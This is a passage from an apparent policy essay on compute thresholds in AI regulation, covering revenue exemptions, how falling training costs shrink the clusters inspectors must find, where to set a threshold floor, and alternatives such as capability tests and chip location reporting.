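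Sacks's point about what happens "eventually" is better, because the revenue test rises only with inflation while many AI companies grow much faster. A company with $300 million in AI revenue that grows 50% a year would pass $500 million in its second year. A yearly review could raise the figure, and Anthropic has already changed its own idea of a small developer. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave annual revenue on the order of $100 million as an example cutoff.

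A developer with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million research budget would pass neither test, so it would be exempt. Yet its research budget would pay for more than twenty runs of 10^26 FLOP at 2026 prices. Under Anthropic's framework, the government also could not block a dangerous model from this developer, because that power applies only to the large companies that have the other duties.

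This gap widens as training gets cheaper. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in about four years. With cheaper chips as well, the training run would cost about $140,000. The compute threshold falls to cover such models, but the revenue test exempts most of the companies that become able to afford to build them.

For now the exemption probably misses little, because the largest companies tend to have the best methods as well as the most chips. It will miss more as those methods spread. A legislature could keep the heavy duties for large companies but require every developer above the compute threshold to register the run, take a standard test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. If a small company's model showed dangerous abilities on the test, the heavy duties would apply to that model whatever the company earned.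 This would still burden small developers, but far less than a full set of risk reports and audits.

### When inspectors can no longer see the runs

A reporting law can work without much detection if most companies obey it. To enforce a ban, regulators have to find people who are hiding their training runs, and whether they can depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which its draft treaty would ban training. It considers a run that long unprecedented and thinks inspectors might notice it. The calculation assumes the chips run at nearly top speed. At a more realistic 40% of top speed, the run would take five years.

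That protection disappears quickly as the threshold falls. Even at top speed, the same 16 chips would need 200 years for 10^26 FLOP, but only 73 days for 10^23. The number of chips that can reach a threshold T in time t is

N = T / (s × t)

where s is the speed of one chip. If the threshold falls tenfold, inspectors have to find clusters a tenth the size to keep the same protection. The Institute already doubts that they could reliably find clusters of 16.

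In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett argues that lowering the threshold works only while dangerous training needs data centres that governments monitor. Once people can do that training on small clusters nobody monitors, a lower threshold no longer helps. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since governments can't make researchers forget a method.

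One H100 running at full speed for a year performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold that starts at 10^26 falls to that level in 7.3 years if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, in 4.5 years at 6×, and in two years at 60×, the top of the range Barnett cites. These dates depend on the starting point, and nobody knows whether danger begins at the capabilities that 10^26 FLOP can produce today. One chip's memory would also limit the models it could train.

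Hidden training could become practical before then if people learn to spread a run across many small, legal clusters. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious data traffic, but says competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

backslashN took McCandlish's disclosure as a sign that the dangerous point is close and may already have arrived. Some plans would make algorithmic research public on the assumption that only monitored clusters could put it to use. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, that assumption looks weaker. But even a 10^25 run takes about 3,200 H100s for three months, which is hard to hide. The disclosure removes some of the margin, and how long the rest lasts depends on the rate of progress.

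A strict ban wouldn't necessarily slow algorithmic progress. Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap set at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The count leaves out failed experiments, which also use compute, and the larger runs that confirm a method works at scale. But researchers with little compute might concentrate on methods that need little, and those methods would make a low threshold ineffective fastest.

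A threshold can also fail if regulators miss a single training run. A frontier model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and governments have no reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. *The Closing Window* recommends preventing dangerous models from being trained, because controlling them afterward would mean monitoring even small clusters. It acknowledges that such thorough monitoring is less useful to governments that accept less certainty, for example by relying on companies' reports.

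### Where to put a floor

A floor is a level below which the compute threshold stops falling. The right place for it depends on what the law does.

10^24 FLOP seems a reasonable floor for a reporting duty. A run of that size still costs several hundred thousand dollars, so registering it and testing the model would not take up most of the budget. At 10^23, the paperwork could cost as much as the training. An agency would also have too many small models to examine, most of them harmless.

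The floor for a ban should depend on the largest cluster that inspectors leave unmonitored. If they ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s, the formula puts the floor at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming a hidden run that lasts a year at 40% of top speed. Inspectors who could find clusters of four chips could enforce a threshold of about 5 × 10^22. A ban with a lower threshold might still deter honest companies and cloud providers, but would do little against anyone willing to break it. The Institute's 10^22 line, chosen to spare hobbyists, is a sensible lower limit for any rule of this kind.

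A falling threshold may reach its floor sooner than expected. If the 10^26 threshold had fallen 6× a year since October 2023, it would have passed 10^24 around May 2026. Once it is held at a floor, the threshold goes out of date just as a fixed one does, so another method is needed.

Tests of ability come closest to measuring what legislators care about. McCandlish, according to IT之家, wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. But regulators can test a finished model only after training, when it is too late to ban that training. Kaplan notes that developers can use pretraining loss to forecast a model's strength, though this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. An agency also needs a way to choose which of many small models to test. One option is for every developer to run a cheap screening test before release, with a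 full evaluation for any model that scores as well as a named reference model.

Placing duties on companies would avoid the need to count operations. These duties suit large developers, whose internal use of AI can be risky regardless of the size of any one training run, but they don't cover small firms with dangerous models.

Hardware controls could reach developers of any size. *The Closing Window* proposes chips that work only if they report their location. It also proposes fewer direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing from large data centres instead. These controls have to start early, because governments will find it hard to track chips that people have already bought freely. Even then, the controls would not cover chips sold before the rules took effect.

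None of this would catch everyone. In the second half of its framework, Anthropic therefore asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the attackers get their AI. Stockpiles, disease surveillance and stronger infrastructure take years to build, so governments can't wait until the threshold reaches its floor to start on these either.

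There is a good case for writing the floor into a reporting law from the start. Small developers would know that the compute rule alone will never reach them, and the floor would limit the damage if errors in the index push the threshold too low. But legislators would be choosing the number before they know which abilities small models will have, and with a permanent floor, developers would know exactly how much compute they could always use unnoticed. A ban should therefore have a floor that officials can lower as inspection improves.

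In both cases, the law should say what replaces the threshold and require the agency to start preparing well before the threshold reaches the floor. If the floor is 10^24 and the agency begins when the threshold passes 10^25, it has about 25 months to get the tests ready if the threshold falls by a factor of 3 each year, or 15 months if it falls by a factor of 6.
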